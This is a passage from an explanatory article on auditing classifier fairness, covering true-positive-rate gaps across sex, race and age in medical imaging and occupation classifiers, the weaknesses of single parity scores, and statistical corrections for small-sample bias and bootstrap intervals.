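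Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained the same type of neural network on three public datasets with 14 labels each. They also merged the datasets into one of 707,626 images, with the eight labels that all three share. For each label, they subtracted the lowest group TPR from the highest, then averaged these gaps over labels. Each figure is also a mean over five training runs.

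| Groups compared | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sexes | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.190 | 0.045 |
| Five age bands | 0.245 | 0.270 | 0.413 | 0.215 |
| Six racial groups | 0.226 | – | – | – |
| Three insurance types | 0.100 | – | – | – |

In MIMIC-CXR, women had the lower TPR for 10 of 13 diseases. Hispanic patients had a lower TPR than the median group for 9 of the 13, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, did for 10. The paper says that women fare worst in every dataset, but they had the lower TPR for only 7 of 13 diseases in CheXpert and 4 of 7 in the merged data, the smallest possible majority in each case.

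The rows aren't directly comparable, because the difference between the highest and lowest of six groups tends to be larger than the difference between two groups. Very small groups also tend to widen the gap. Native American patients account for 0.29% of the MIMIC-CXR images, which leaves about a hundred test images across all diseases. In ChestX-ray8, the classifier found every case of emphysema in one age band and none in another, a gap of 1.00, but only 1% of the dataset's images come from people over 80.

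Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that merging data from several hospitals reduces bias, since the merged collection has the smallest gaps. But the merged collection also has only eight labels, so part of the improvement may come from averaging over a different set of diseases.

They also looked for the pattern that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found, by correlating each group's TPR gaps with its share of the patients who have each disease. Only 6 of 33 correlations were significant, and they concluded that a group's gaps and shares are not often related. But each correlation used at most 14 labels, and because they ran 33 tests, they required a p-value below 0.0015. A correlation of 0.74, as strong as the one for scrubbed biographies, would have failed that test. Most of the coefficients were positive, so a similar but weaker pattern is possible. Individual cases show more persuasively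 that a group's share doesn't determine its gap. In ChestX-ray8, women are 45% of the patients with consolidation, with nodules and with a collapsed lung, but the gaps are −0.155, −0.079 and 0.047.

Newer systems learn from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without a list of labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero. On 666 images, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those of three radiologists, but its gaps between groups in missed findings were larger than theirs for all three conditions the paper examines most closely.

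They then measured the gaps for 48 findings in a Spanish dataset. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 findings, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points. That interval seems far too narrow, because the gap was calculated from 102 cases. If half of them were women, chance alone could shift the gap by up to about 19 points either way.

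Like the scrubbed biographies, an X-ray can reveal a group attribute that it doesn't state. Radiologists who tried to guess patients' race from X-rays did barely better than chance, but Yang and colleagues could predict it from CheXzero's internal representation of the image. Given one Black patient and one other patient, their method would rank the Black patient as more likely to be Black 78% of the time. This shows that the information is available to the model, but it doesn't show that the information causes the missed findings.

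For rare diseases, the gap between groups can look small because the classifier misses nearly everyone. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the MIMIC-CXR images with a longer list of 40 labels, 13 of them rare. With standard training, their classifier missed 85.9% of the rare findings overall (a TPR of 14.1%) and 96.0% in the worst-served racial group (a TPR of 4.0%). The difference is only about 10 points, but the classifier was less than a third as likely to recognise a rare finding in that group as in patients overall.

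Four other training methods, including one designed to protect the worst-off group, left the overall miss rate between 85.1% and 88.8%. Lowering the cut-offs for rare findings reduced it more. Without retraining the model, Pham and colleagues cut the miss rate from 86.6% to 74.1% overall and from 94.5% to 88.0% in the worst-served racial group. However, the classifier then flagged 19.3 rare findings per 100 studies instead of 6.4, which left more for people to check.

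The effect looked much larger in a repeat of the exercise on VinDr-CXR, a smaller dataset. The miss rate for the worse-served sex fell from 50.7% to 15.7%, which is below the overall rate of 26.9%. This is possible because only 49% of the test images record the patient's sex, and the comparison leaves out the rest. The whole test set contains 56 rare findings.

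## What does a single score hide?

An RMS TPR gap between women and men over 28 occupations reduces 56 rates to one number. Classifiers that treat people very differently can therefore get the same score, and a classifier that nobody would want can get a perfect score.

### Which group the gaps favour

Squaring a gap removes its sign. Suppose three classifiers sort people into the same four occupations, and every gap is 10 percentage points in size. The table gives women's TPR minus men's.

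| Women's share of the occupation | Classifier C | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20% | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 80% | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| RMS TPR gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the signed gaps | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of gap with women's share | undefined | 0.99 | −0.99 |

Classifiers C, D and E all have a parity score of 0.90. C correctly identifies women less often than men in every occupation. D has a higher true positive rate for whichever sex is the majority in an occupation, so every imbalance is larger among the people it correctly identifies. E has a higher rate for the minority sex, which makes every imbalance smaller.

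Dropping the sign of each gap stops opposite gaps from cancelling. This mattered when Lin and colleagues applied a method called Self-Debiasing to Llama 3.2. The model remained 6.1 points more accurate for women than for men, but its RMS TPR gap rose from 25.6 to 30.2 points.

An auditor can recover part of the lost information by publishing the signed mean next to the RMS. If the two are equal in size, as for C, every class has the same gap in the same direction. The correlation between the gaps and women's share separates D from E, but it is undefined when all the gaps are equal. To see which gender has the higher true positive rate in each occupation, readers need the signed gap for each class. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* defines its gaps in this form.

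### How high the rates are

A TPR gap also doesn't show how high the two rates are, or their ratio, which determines how much an imbalance grows. Suppose women are 20% of an occupation. If the TPR is 0.60 for women and 0.80 for men, women make up 15.8% of the people correctly identified. With TPRs of 0.70 and 0.90 they make up 16.3%, but with TPRs of 0.05 and 0.25 they make up only 4.8%, although the gap is 20 points in all three cases. The level matters most where TPRs are low, as they often are in rare classes.

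Reporting both groups' TPRs solves this, but it may not settle which classifier is better. Han and colleagues compare two saved versions of a classifier. The nine-round version has a TPR gap for DJs between women and men but hardly any between wealthy and other countries. The five-round version has both gaps but seems to recognise more DJs overall. Choosing between them requires deciding whether recognising more DJs justifies the larger gap between countries.

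### The classifier that gives everyone the same label

A program that labels every biography "professor" has a TPR of 1 for professors and 0 for the other 27 occupations, for women and men alike, so all 28 gaps are zero and the parity score is 1. Assigning labels at random also gives a score of 1, apart from chance differences, if women and men have the same odds of getting each label.

A milder version of the problem affects any class that a classifier rarely recognises. Suppose the two groups are equally large within a class and the overall TPR is $t$. The groups' TPRs then average $t$, and neither can be below 0 or above 1, so

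$$|\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1| \;\le\; \min\{2t,\; 2(1-t)\}.$$

Very bad classifiers and very good ones both get high parity scores, because the overall TPR limits how large the gap can be. At an overall TPR of 5% or 95%, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, while at 50% it can reach 100 points.

Something close to the constant classifier has turned up in a real experiment. Han and colleagues tested INLP, a method that repeatedly removes from a text's numerical representation whatever a simple classifier could use to predict the person's group. More rounds of removal improve parity and reduce accuracy. When they chose the number of rounds that gave the highest parity on their development data, the resulting model had a parity score of 100.0% on the test data and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training data, so the model was probably labelling nearly everyone a professor.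 (Its parity score on the development data was 86.6%, lower than a strictly constant classifier should get, so a few people may have received other labels.)

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy alongside the TPR gap. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) reports both for the biographies. One method it tests, AdvEns, has an RMS TPR gap of only 6.1 points but an accuracy of 60.2%. A constant classifier is even easier to spot from the mean TPR over classes. Labelling everyone a professor gives an accuracy of about 30%, but the mean TPR over the 28 occupations is 1/28, or 3.6%.

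Parity scores can also stay nearly constant while accuracy changes. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with and without eight methods for reducing bias. They varied the share of happy tweets in the training data from 20% to 80%, while keeping the two dialects of English equally common in each class. Parity scores stayed between about 0.82 and 0.90, but for most of the methods accuracy depended strongly on the share of happy tweets. Two methods were clearly better than the rest, a difference that would have been hard to see from the parity scores alone.

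### Which classes matter most

With equal weights, a classifier with a 20-point gap for surgeons and none for DJs gets the same score as one with those gaps reversed. For these two classes alone, the RMS is 0.141 in both cases. An auditor who thinks missing a surgeon does more harm than missing a DJ can use unequal weights. If surgeons count five times as much as DJs, the first classifier scores 0.183 and the second 0.082.

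The weight of five can be hard to justify. A hospital may know that missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a sprain, but a recruitment site has no such reason to rank careers, since an overlooked DJ loses work just as an overlooked surgeon does. Equal weights are defensible there. Publishing the gap for each class lets readers apply their own weights.

A combined score also doesn't show which classes are benefits. Suppose the lender with the tiers prime, subprime and reject has a TPR for prime that is 10 points higher for women than for men, and a TPR for reject that is 10 points lower. Both differences help women, since a larger share of the women who deserve the best terms get them and a smaller share of those who should be refused are refused. But the signed gaps are +0.10 and −0.10, so they cancel in the signed mean. Before averaging signed gaps, the auditor has to reverse the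 sign for every class that is a penalty.

Shao and colleagues' score gives the same weight to the gaps for helpful and unhelpful answers. A user benefits when the classifier recognises a helpful answer but hardly benefits when it recognises an unhelpful one, so equal weighting suits this task less well than it suits classifying occupations.

### False positives and precision

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 women, including 100 surgeons, and 1,000 men, including 400 surgeons. In each group, it correctly identifies 80% of the surgeons and wrongly labels 5% of the non-surgeons as surgeons. Its TPR gaps are zero, and it even satisfies equalised odds.

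| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labelled surgeon | 80 | 320 |
| Others labelled surgeon | 45 | 30 |
| Precision | 80/125 = 0.64 | 320/350 = 0.91 |

A recruiter who contacts everyone labeled a surgeon finds that more than a third of the women aren't surgeons, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men. Whether this is unfair is debatable, because the classifier correctly identifies male and female surgeons at the same rate. But the recruiter may well stop trusting the label for women, and nobody could predict that from the TPR gap alone. FPRs could differ too. With more than two classes, the classifier can also give men and women different wrong labels even when their TPRs are equal.

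A study may have good reason to leave out false positives. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, give the example of software that filters CVs. One might forgive a gap in FPRs more readily than a gap in TPRs, because a TPR gap means that the software overlooks qualified candidates of one sex more often. They accept a single measure if a study explains which harm it captures, but few of the studies they surveyed did so. Of 36 papers on reducing gender bias in language technology, about a third did not measure how a system performs on a task, and only two reported more than three such measures.

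### How far the measures disagree

Orgad and Belinkov applied nine measures to one classifier of biographies, built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa. Six of the measures come from the gaps in TPR, FPR and precision. For each of these, they added up the absolute gaps over the 28 occupations, and they also correlated the signed gaps with the share of women in the occupation. The other three are sums of distances between probability distributions:

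- Independence compares the predictions for each sex with the predictions for everyone, as demographic parity does.
- Separation makes the same comparison within each true class, as equalised odds does.
- Sufficiency looks at people with the same prediction and compares their true classes, which makes it a relative of precision.

The classifier stayed the same, and only the test data changed. One version of the data had the original mix of women and men. The other two balanced the sexes within each occupation, one by repeating biographies (oversampling) and the other by discarding some (subsampling).

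| Measure | Original | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| TPR gaps, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| FPR gaps, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| FPR gaps, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
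| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Balancing the test data makes the classifier look fairer by independence and separation, and less fair by the sum of precision gaps. Whether it looks fairer by sufficiency depends on the balancing method. The TPR measures barely change, which is a point in their favour. A TPR is an average over the members of one group in one class, so its expected value doesn't depend on how many members there are.

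The correlation for precision changes sign because precision depends on how many true members of a class are in the data. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 20 other women and 5 other men as nurses. With 100 female and 10 male nurses in the data, precision is 90/110 (0.82) for women and 8/13 (0.62) for men. With 50 of each, it is 45/65 (0.69) for women and 40/45 (0.89) for men. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test data for finding out what a model has learned, but a recruiter who wants to know how far to trust the label needs precision measured on the real mix of people.

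A companion study by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, lets us check whether our judgment of a debiasing method depends on the measure. They trained the same kind of classifier on the original biographies, two balanced versions, and text without names and gendered words. They always tested on balanced data and averaged each figure over ten training runs.

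| Measure | No correction | Repeating biographies | Discarding biographies | Removing gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, sum | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| TPR gaps, correlation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| FPR gaps, sum | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| FPR gaps, correlation | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Separation | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
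| Accuracy | 86.1% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 85.1% |

Discarding biographies performs best on every measure, but the size of its improvement ranges from 33% for the sum of TPR gaps to 87% for sufficiency. For repeating biographies, even the direction of the change depends on the measure. The sum of TPR gaps falls but the sum of FPR gaps rises, and both changes are statistically significant.

There were more conflicts when the team left RoBERTa itself unchanged and trained only the final layer, which picks the occupation. In this setup, removing gendered words made the FPR gaps follow the share of women slightly less closely (the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.55) but made them larger in total (their sum rose from 0.087 to 0.112).

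The table leaves out precision because the two papers contradict each other on it. For the uncorrected classifier on balanced data, Orgad and colleagues report a correlation of +0.40 and a sum of 0.015, while *Choose Your Lenses* reports −0.89 and 3.69. The papers nearly agree on the other seven measures, so they must have calculated precision differently.

In more recent work, Grazioso and colleagues scored their three-class model of the Adult data by several criteria. The largest difference between women and men was 0.037 for accuracy, 0.065 for precision, 0.323 for selection rates and 0.334 for equalised odds. With a limit of 0.1, the model would pass on accuracy and precision but fail on selection rates and equalised odds. They did not compare debiasing methods, so their results only concern how a single model is judged.

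*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), by contrast, found that three common measures tended to improve together. It applied eight methods to 32 two-class tasks, giving 256 before-and-after comparisons. The measures were based on selection rates, on TPRs, and on TPRs and FPRs together. This result is reassuring for anyone who tracks only one of them, but not very surprising, because the third measure contains the second and, by the identity in the first section, the gap in selection rates is partly made up of the TPR and FPR gaps. None of the three includes precision, which was the most erratic measure in the biographies.

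### Choosing among hundreds of models

A table of per-class gaps is fine for judging one classifier, but developers usually have to choose among many. Four debiasing methods with 30 settings each and five training runs per setting produce 600 models. With four groups and 28 occupations, that makes 67,200 TPRs, which is too many to compare by eye. A program that searches for the best setting also needs a single number to optimise. Fixing the formula in advance stops a developer from later picking out the classes that make a favourite model look good.

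The number should include accuracy, or the search may end at a constant classifier. Han and colleagues use the distance to the optimum, which treats accuracy and the parity score as coordinates and measures how far a model is from the point where both are 1:

$$\mathrm{DTO}=\sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2+(1-\text{parity})^2}.$$

A lower distance is better. The table shows the distance for three of their models, all trained on the biographies. A-ADV is an adversarial method, which trains the classifier against a second model trained to predict each person's group. The last column gives the distance when the parity score uses the mean of the four groups' deviations from the overall TPR instead of their sum.

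| Model | Accuracy | Parity score | Distance | Distance with mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, few rounds | 81.4% | 62.4% | 41.9 | 20.8 |
| A-ADV | 69.7% | 78.8% | 36.9 | 30.8 |
| INLP, highest parity | 29.8% | 100.0% | 70.2 | 70.2 |

The near-constant classifier ranks last, as it should, but the order of the other two depends on the formula. A-ADV ranks first with the sum. Dividing every gap by four makes parity differences count for less, and INLP then ranks first by a wide margin. The scale of the gap determines how much accuracy offsets a given change in parity. With the sum, one point of parity offsets about two points of accuracy at the first INLP model.

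Other ways of combining the two goals have the same problem. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, SmolLM2-1.7B is the best of the 16 language models for some weightings of accuracy against the demographic parity gap, although it is less than half as accurate as Gemma 3 4B. It ranks above Gemma if a one-point smaller gap is worth more than about 3.6 points of accuracy.

Comparing methods is harder still, because each method can produce many models. Han and colleagues compared INLP with three adversarial methods, using each of seven rules to pick one setting per method. One rule was to choose the most accurate model, and another was to choose the model with the highest parity among those that lost at most 10 points of accuracy. Each of the four methods ranked first by distance under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule.

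They instead compare whole trade-off curves. For each method, they keep the models that no other setting beats on both accuracy and parity, and plot parity against accuracy. The area under this curve measures how good the method's trade-offs are overall, without requiring a choice of setting. DADV, an adversarial method, had the highest score at 44.5, compared with 44.0 for A-ADV and 39.8 for INLP.

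The area under the curve is also a single number, and it can hide the fact that two curves cross. The curves of DADV and A-ADV cross, so each is better over part of the range. The full area also counts models that are too inaccurate to use. Han and colleagues therefore propose a partial area, which counts only the part of the curve above a minimum accuracy or parity. A hospital that requires at least 80% accuracy can ignore everything below that, which may change the ranking.

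Once the score and the curve have narrowed 600 models to a handful, it is practical to look at the individual classes again. A chart like the one in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* can show 28 occupations together by plotting each one's signed gap against its share of women. The largest gap should be reported on a separate line, with the name of its class. A classifier with a gap of 50 points for surgeons and none in the other 27 occupations has an RMS TPR gap of 0.094, which still passes the 0.1 threshold.

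## How far can a score from a finite sample be trusted?

An auditor measures TPRs on a test set, which contains only some of the people the classifier will be used on. Another test set of the same size would give different rates, and the fewer people a rate covers, the more it would change. A TPR covers only the members of one group who truly belong to one class, so even a large dataset can include very few of them. In *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023) used the roughly 400,000 occupation biographies, but their training data included fewer than 100 female DJs and fewer than 100 male paralegals. They tested on 20% of the biographies, so the test set probably had fewer than 30 of each. They reduced the gaps for surgeons and models, but left other occupations alone because these held too little information.

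### Why chance makes gaps look larger

If a classifier recognises a share $p$ of all the people in one group and class, and the test set contains $n$ of them, the observed TPR, $\hat p$, equals $p$ on average and has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in $\hat p$. With a TPR of 0.7 and 25 women in the test set, the standard error is 0.092, or about 9 percentage points.

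The difference between two observed TPRs is also correct on average, as long as it keeps its sign. Squaring it introduces a bias. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the variances of two separate groups add up. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)^2\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}.$$

Suppose the classifier recognises exactly 70% of female DJs and 70% of male DJs, so the true gap is zero, and the test set has 25 women and 1,000 men who are DJs. The variance of the measured gap is 0.21/25 = 0.0084 from the women plus 0.21/1,000 = 0.0002 from the men, or 0.0086 in total. The square root of this is 0.093, so DJs add as much to an RMS TPR gap, on average, as a class with a real gap of 9.3 points. If all 28 occupations looked like this, a classifier with no true gaps would get a parity score of about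 0.91.

Nearly all of the noise comes from the smaller group. Testing 10,000 men instead of 1,000 lowers it only from 0.093 to 0.092, while testing 100 women instead of 25 lowers it to 0.048.

Chance inflates small gaps the most, so the bias matters most for classifiers closest to parity. With the same numbers of people, a true gap of 0.10 (TPRs of 0.65 and 0.75) appears as 0.139, while a true gap of 0.30 (TPRs of 0.50 and 0.80) appears as 0.316.

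### The same bias in other scores

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six ways of summarising differences between groups: the largest rate minus the smallest, the largest divided by the smallest, the largest deviation from the mean, the mean deviation, the variance, and the generalised entropy index, a measure of inequality. All except the variance came from papers or fairness software.

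They proved that the variance and the two measures of deviation come out too high on average, and relied on a simulation for the other three measures. They split about 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, gave each group a true rate, and drew the observed results 1,000 times. All six measures overstated the disparity, even when every group had the same true rate. The bias grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. An auditor could therefore conclude that a classifier treats 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups, even when the true spread is the same.

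Measures that depend on the highest and lowest rates also tend to grow with the number of groups, because an unusually high or low rate is more likely to occur by chance when there are more groups. If every group has a true TPR of 0.7 and 25 members in the class, the highest observed TPR exceeds the lowest by about 0.10 on average with two groups, 0.19 with four, 0.28 with ten and 0.40 with forty.

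### Subtracting the noise

Lum and colleagues chose the variance because its bias has a simple formula. With $K$ groups and a standard error of $\sigma_k$ for group $k$, the expected observed variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_K)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 .$$

We can estimate the last term from the data and subtract it. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for combining results from different experiments.

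With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so this formula is the earlier one divided by two. The same subtraction therefore works for the RMS TPR gap. The example below uses invented counts for three occupations. The estimated noise is the sum of $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ over the two sexes.

| Class | Women recognised | Men recognised | Gap (women minus men) | Squared gap | Estimated noise | Squared gap minus noise |
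|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJ | 14 of 25 | 700 of 1,000 | −0.14 | 0.0196 | 0.0105 | 0.0091 |
| Surgeon | 224 of 400 | 700 of 1,000 | −0.14 | 0.0196 | 0.0008 | 0.0188 |
| Nurse | 720 of 1,000 | 28 of 40 | +0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0056 | −0.0052 |

The ordinary RMS TPR gap is 0.115. Averaging the last column and taking the square root gives a corrected value of 0.087.

The negative number for nurses has to stay in the average, even though a squared gap cannot be negative. Replacing it with zero would bring back some of the bias, because classes in which chance shrank the gap would no longer fully offset those in which chance enlarged it. Lum and colleagues replace a negative value with zero only in the final result.

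### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

A score should come with an interval that shows how uncertain it is. The bootstrap is a common way to get one. The auditor draws people from the test set at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

This works badly for disparity scores because it adds noise to noise. The resampled rates vary around the observed TPRs, which already differ from the true ones by chance. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a resampled rate, counting both rounds of chance, is

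$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_k^{*})=\frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}-\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k^{2}},$$

which is almost double that of the original rate. For the 25 female DJs with a true TPR of 0.7, it is 0.0165 instead of 0.0084. Cochran's correction removes only one of the two rounds. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts an estimate of the full amount from each resampled variance.

Lum and colleagues tested the three versions on 100 simulated groups with about 5,000 people in total. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in 95% of the repetitions.

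| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different sizes, same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Same size, different true rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different sizes, different true rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on the Adult census records to identify people earning more than $50,000. It was 87.3% accurate. They compared its TPRs across five racial groups and eight age bands, some of which were very small. The oldest band made up only 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people, and its TPR is calculated from only the high earners among them. The uncorrected intervals showed a clear disparity in TPR by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data no longer ruled out equal TPRs.

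The correction changed the finding, but the uncorrected intervals were never good evidence. A variance is zero only if all the observed rates are identical, which rarely happens in a resample, so an uncorrected interval will almost always exclude zero, even when the true rates are equal. A bootstrap interval around an RMS TPR gap has the same problem. The corrected result does not show that the classifier treats the groups equally either, because an interval that includes zero may also include large disparities.

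### Comparing two versions of a classifier

The bias doesn't cancel out when an auditor compares two classifiers on the same people, as Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. In their example, an old model has a TPR of 0.50 in both groups, while its update has 0.50 in one group and 0.55 in the other, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 2,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second, chance adds an average of 1.99 points to the old model's absolute gap but only 0.04 to the new one's, because the new gap is well away from zero. The auditor will therefore measure an average increase of only 3.05 points.

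Repeating the audit in ten periods and averaging the results reduces the random variation by about two-thirds but leaves the bias at 1.95 points. Averaging over many classes has a similar effect, so a stable RMS TPR gap may still be inaccurate.

The choice of interval also matters. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of TPR gaps for updated models whose effects were known. They compared the percentile bootstrap described above with the "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the same range around the original estimate. Both methods used the same data and resamples and gave intervals of the same width. An audit reached a verdict if its interval lay entirely within a half-point margin or entirely to one side of it.

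| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method produces a verdict five times as often as the percentile method, but about one in ten of its verdicts is wrong, compared with one in 27 of the percentile method's. Thirteen of the basic method's wrong verdicts were findings that an update had reduced a disparity when it hadn't.

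### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Another approach tests separately for each group whether chance could explain its gap. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group with everyone else and choose the test by the amount of data. If there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions both inside and outside the group, they use the Wald interval, which is the estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, updates on the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution of gaps.

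Ferrara and colleagues switch methods because the Wald formula can give intervals that are far too narrow for tiny groups. In one of their tests on the Adult data, a group contained only two people, girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The Wald interval for the gap in selection rates ran from −0.204 to −0.192. An interval this narrow arises when the classifier gives both members of a group the same prediction, since the group's estimated variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ is then zero. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two identical results can only produce identical results. The Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488, which better reflects the uncertainty from a sample of two.

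The tests and a fixed limit of 0.1 often gave different results. Some small groups exceeded the limit by amounts that chance could explain, while some large groups had statistically significant gaps within it. Ferrara and colleagues found wider intervals for TPRs than for selection rates, because TPRs are calculated only from people who truly belong to the favourable class.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the test to show that the group is at a disadvantage. Likewise, a classifier that misses a rare disease in 90% of patients could miss it in all 30 patients in a minority group without failing the test. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara uses the term "resolution limit of fairness" for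 the smallest disparity that a test can detect at a given group size.

### Counting only the part that chance can't explain

A test gives a yes or a no, but developers often want a score. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fairer classifiers, builds one from the intervals of Ferrara and colleagues. For a group $S$ with an observed gap $\phi$ and a confidence interval from $\ell$ to $u$, the "significant excess" is

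$$\mathcal{E}(S)=\begin{cases}\max(0,\ \ell) & \text{if } \phi\ge 0,\\ \max(0,\ -u) & \text{if } \phi<0.\end{cases}$$

This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The combined score is the mean over all groups.

In the table above, DJs and surgeons both have a gap of −0.14. The Wald interval for DJs runs from −0.34 to +0.06, which includes 0, so their excess is 0. The sample has many more female surgeons than female DJs, so the interval for surgeons is narrower, from −0.20 to −0.08, and their excess is 0.08. Nurses also have an excess of 0. The mean excess across classes is 0.028, far below the corrected RMS of 0.087.

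The score can count a real disparity in a small group as zero. In the paper's simulation of how often this happens, some groups had a TPR of 0.70 and a large reference group had 0.85. When a group had 120 members of the favourable class, the interval excluded zero in about 95% of runs. When it had five, the interval excluded zero in about 9%, so the score usually counted the same 15-point gap as zero. Groups this small are realistic, since dividing the paper's training sample of 4,522 Adult records by race, sex, age and country of origin produced groups with an average of 4.9 high earners each.

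The measure can also miss a disparity that is spread over many classes. Suppose women's TPR is 10 points lower than men's in all 28 occupations, and each observed gap has a standard error of 9.3 points. Only about one gap in five would be significant, and the mean excess would be around 0.01. The corrected RMS would usually be between 0.08 and 0.12, because it combines the weak evidence from all the classes before setting any negative value to zero.

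The significant excess can still give false alarms. The paper does not adjust the intervals for the number of groups, so about 5% of the groups with no disparity will get a positive value. The measure is best read as a lower estimate of how much disparity the data establish. The paper advises treating a group with zero excess as unresolved, and reporting the raw gaps, intervals and group sizes next to the score.

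### Small and intersecting groups

A classifier may treat women and Black people well on average but Black women badly, so an auditor has reason to examine combinations of attributes. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe a plausible European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which together make 2,592 groups. With one TPR per group in each of 28 occupations, the audit would have to estimate 72,576 TPRs. The test set of the original biographies study would have provided fewer than two people for each, on average.

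Auditors often drop the smallest groups, which makes the score more stable. But a classifier could then fail to recognise everyone in those groups without changing the score. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding these groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

Merging small groups keeps everyone in the audit but can hide differences between those groups. If a classifier recognises 50% of one group of 20 surgeons and 90% of another group of 20, the merged group has a TPR of 70%. If all other surgeons also have a TPR of 70%, the gap disappears. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) instead smooths the rates of small groups with information from reference groups, aiming to reduce the fluctuations that small samples cause. Smoothing can also shrink real gaps. If an auditor added 25 imaginary women with the men's TPR of 0.70 to the 25 female DJs, the observed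 gap would fall from 14 points to 7.

Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. The rule may also discourage developers from collecting data. Suppose a classifier is right for 15% of a group and 85% of the population. If the group is 1% of the sample, its weighted disparity is 0.007. If more data raises the group's share to 20%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), although the classifier is no worse.

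The significant excess has a similar drawback. A 14-point gap scores 0 in a test with 25 women and 0.08 in a test with 400, so a developer who tests more women can expect a worse score for the same classifier.

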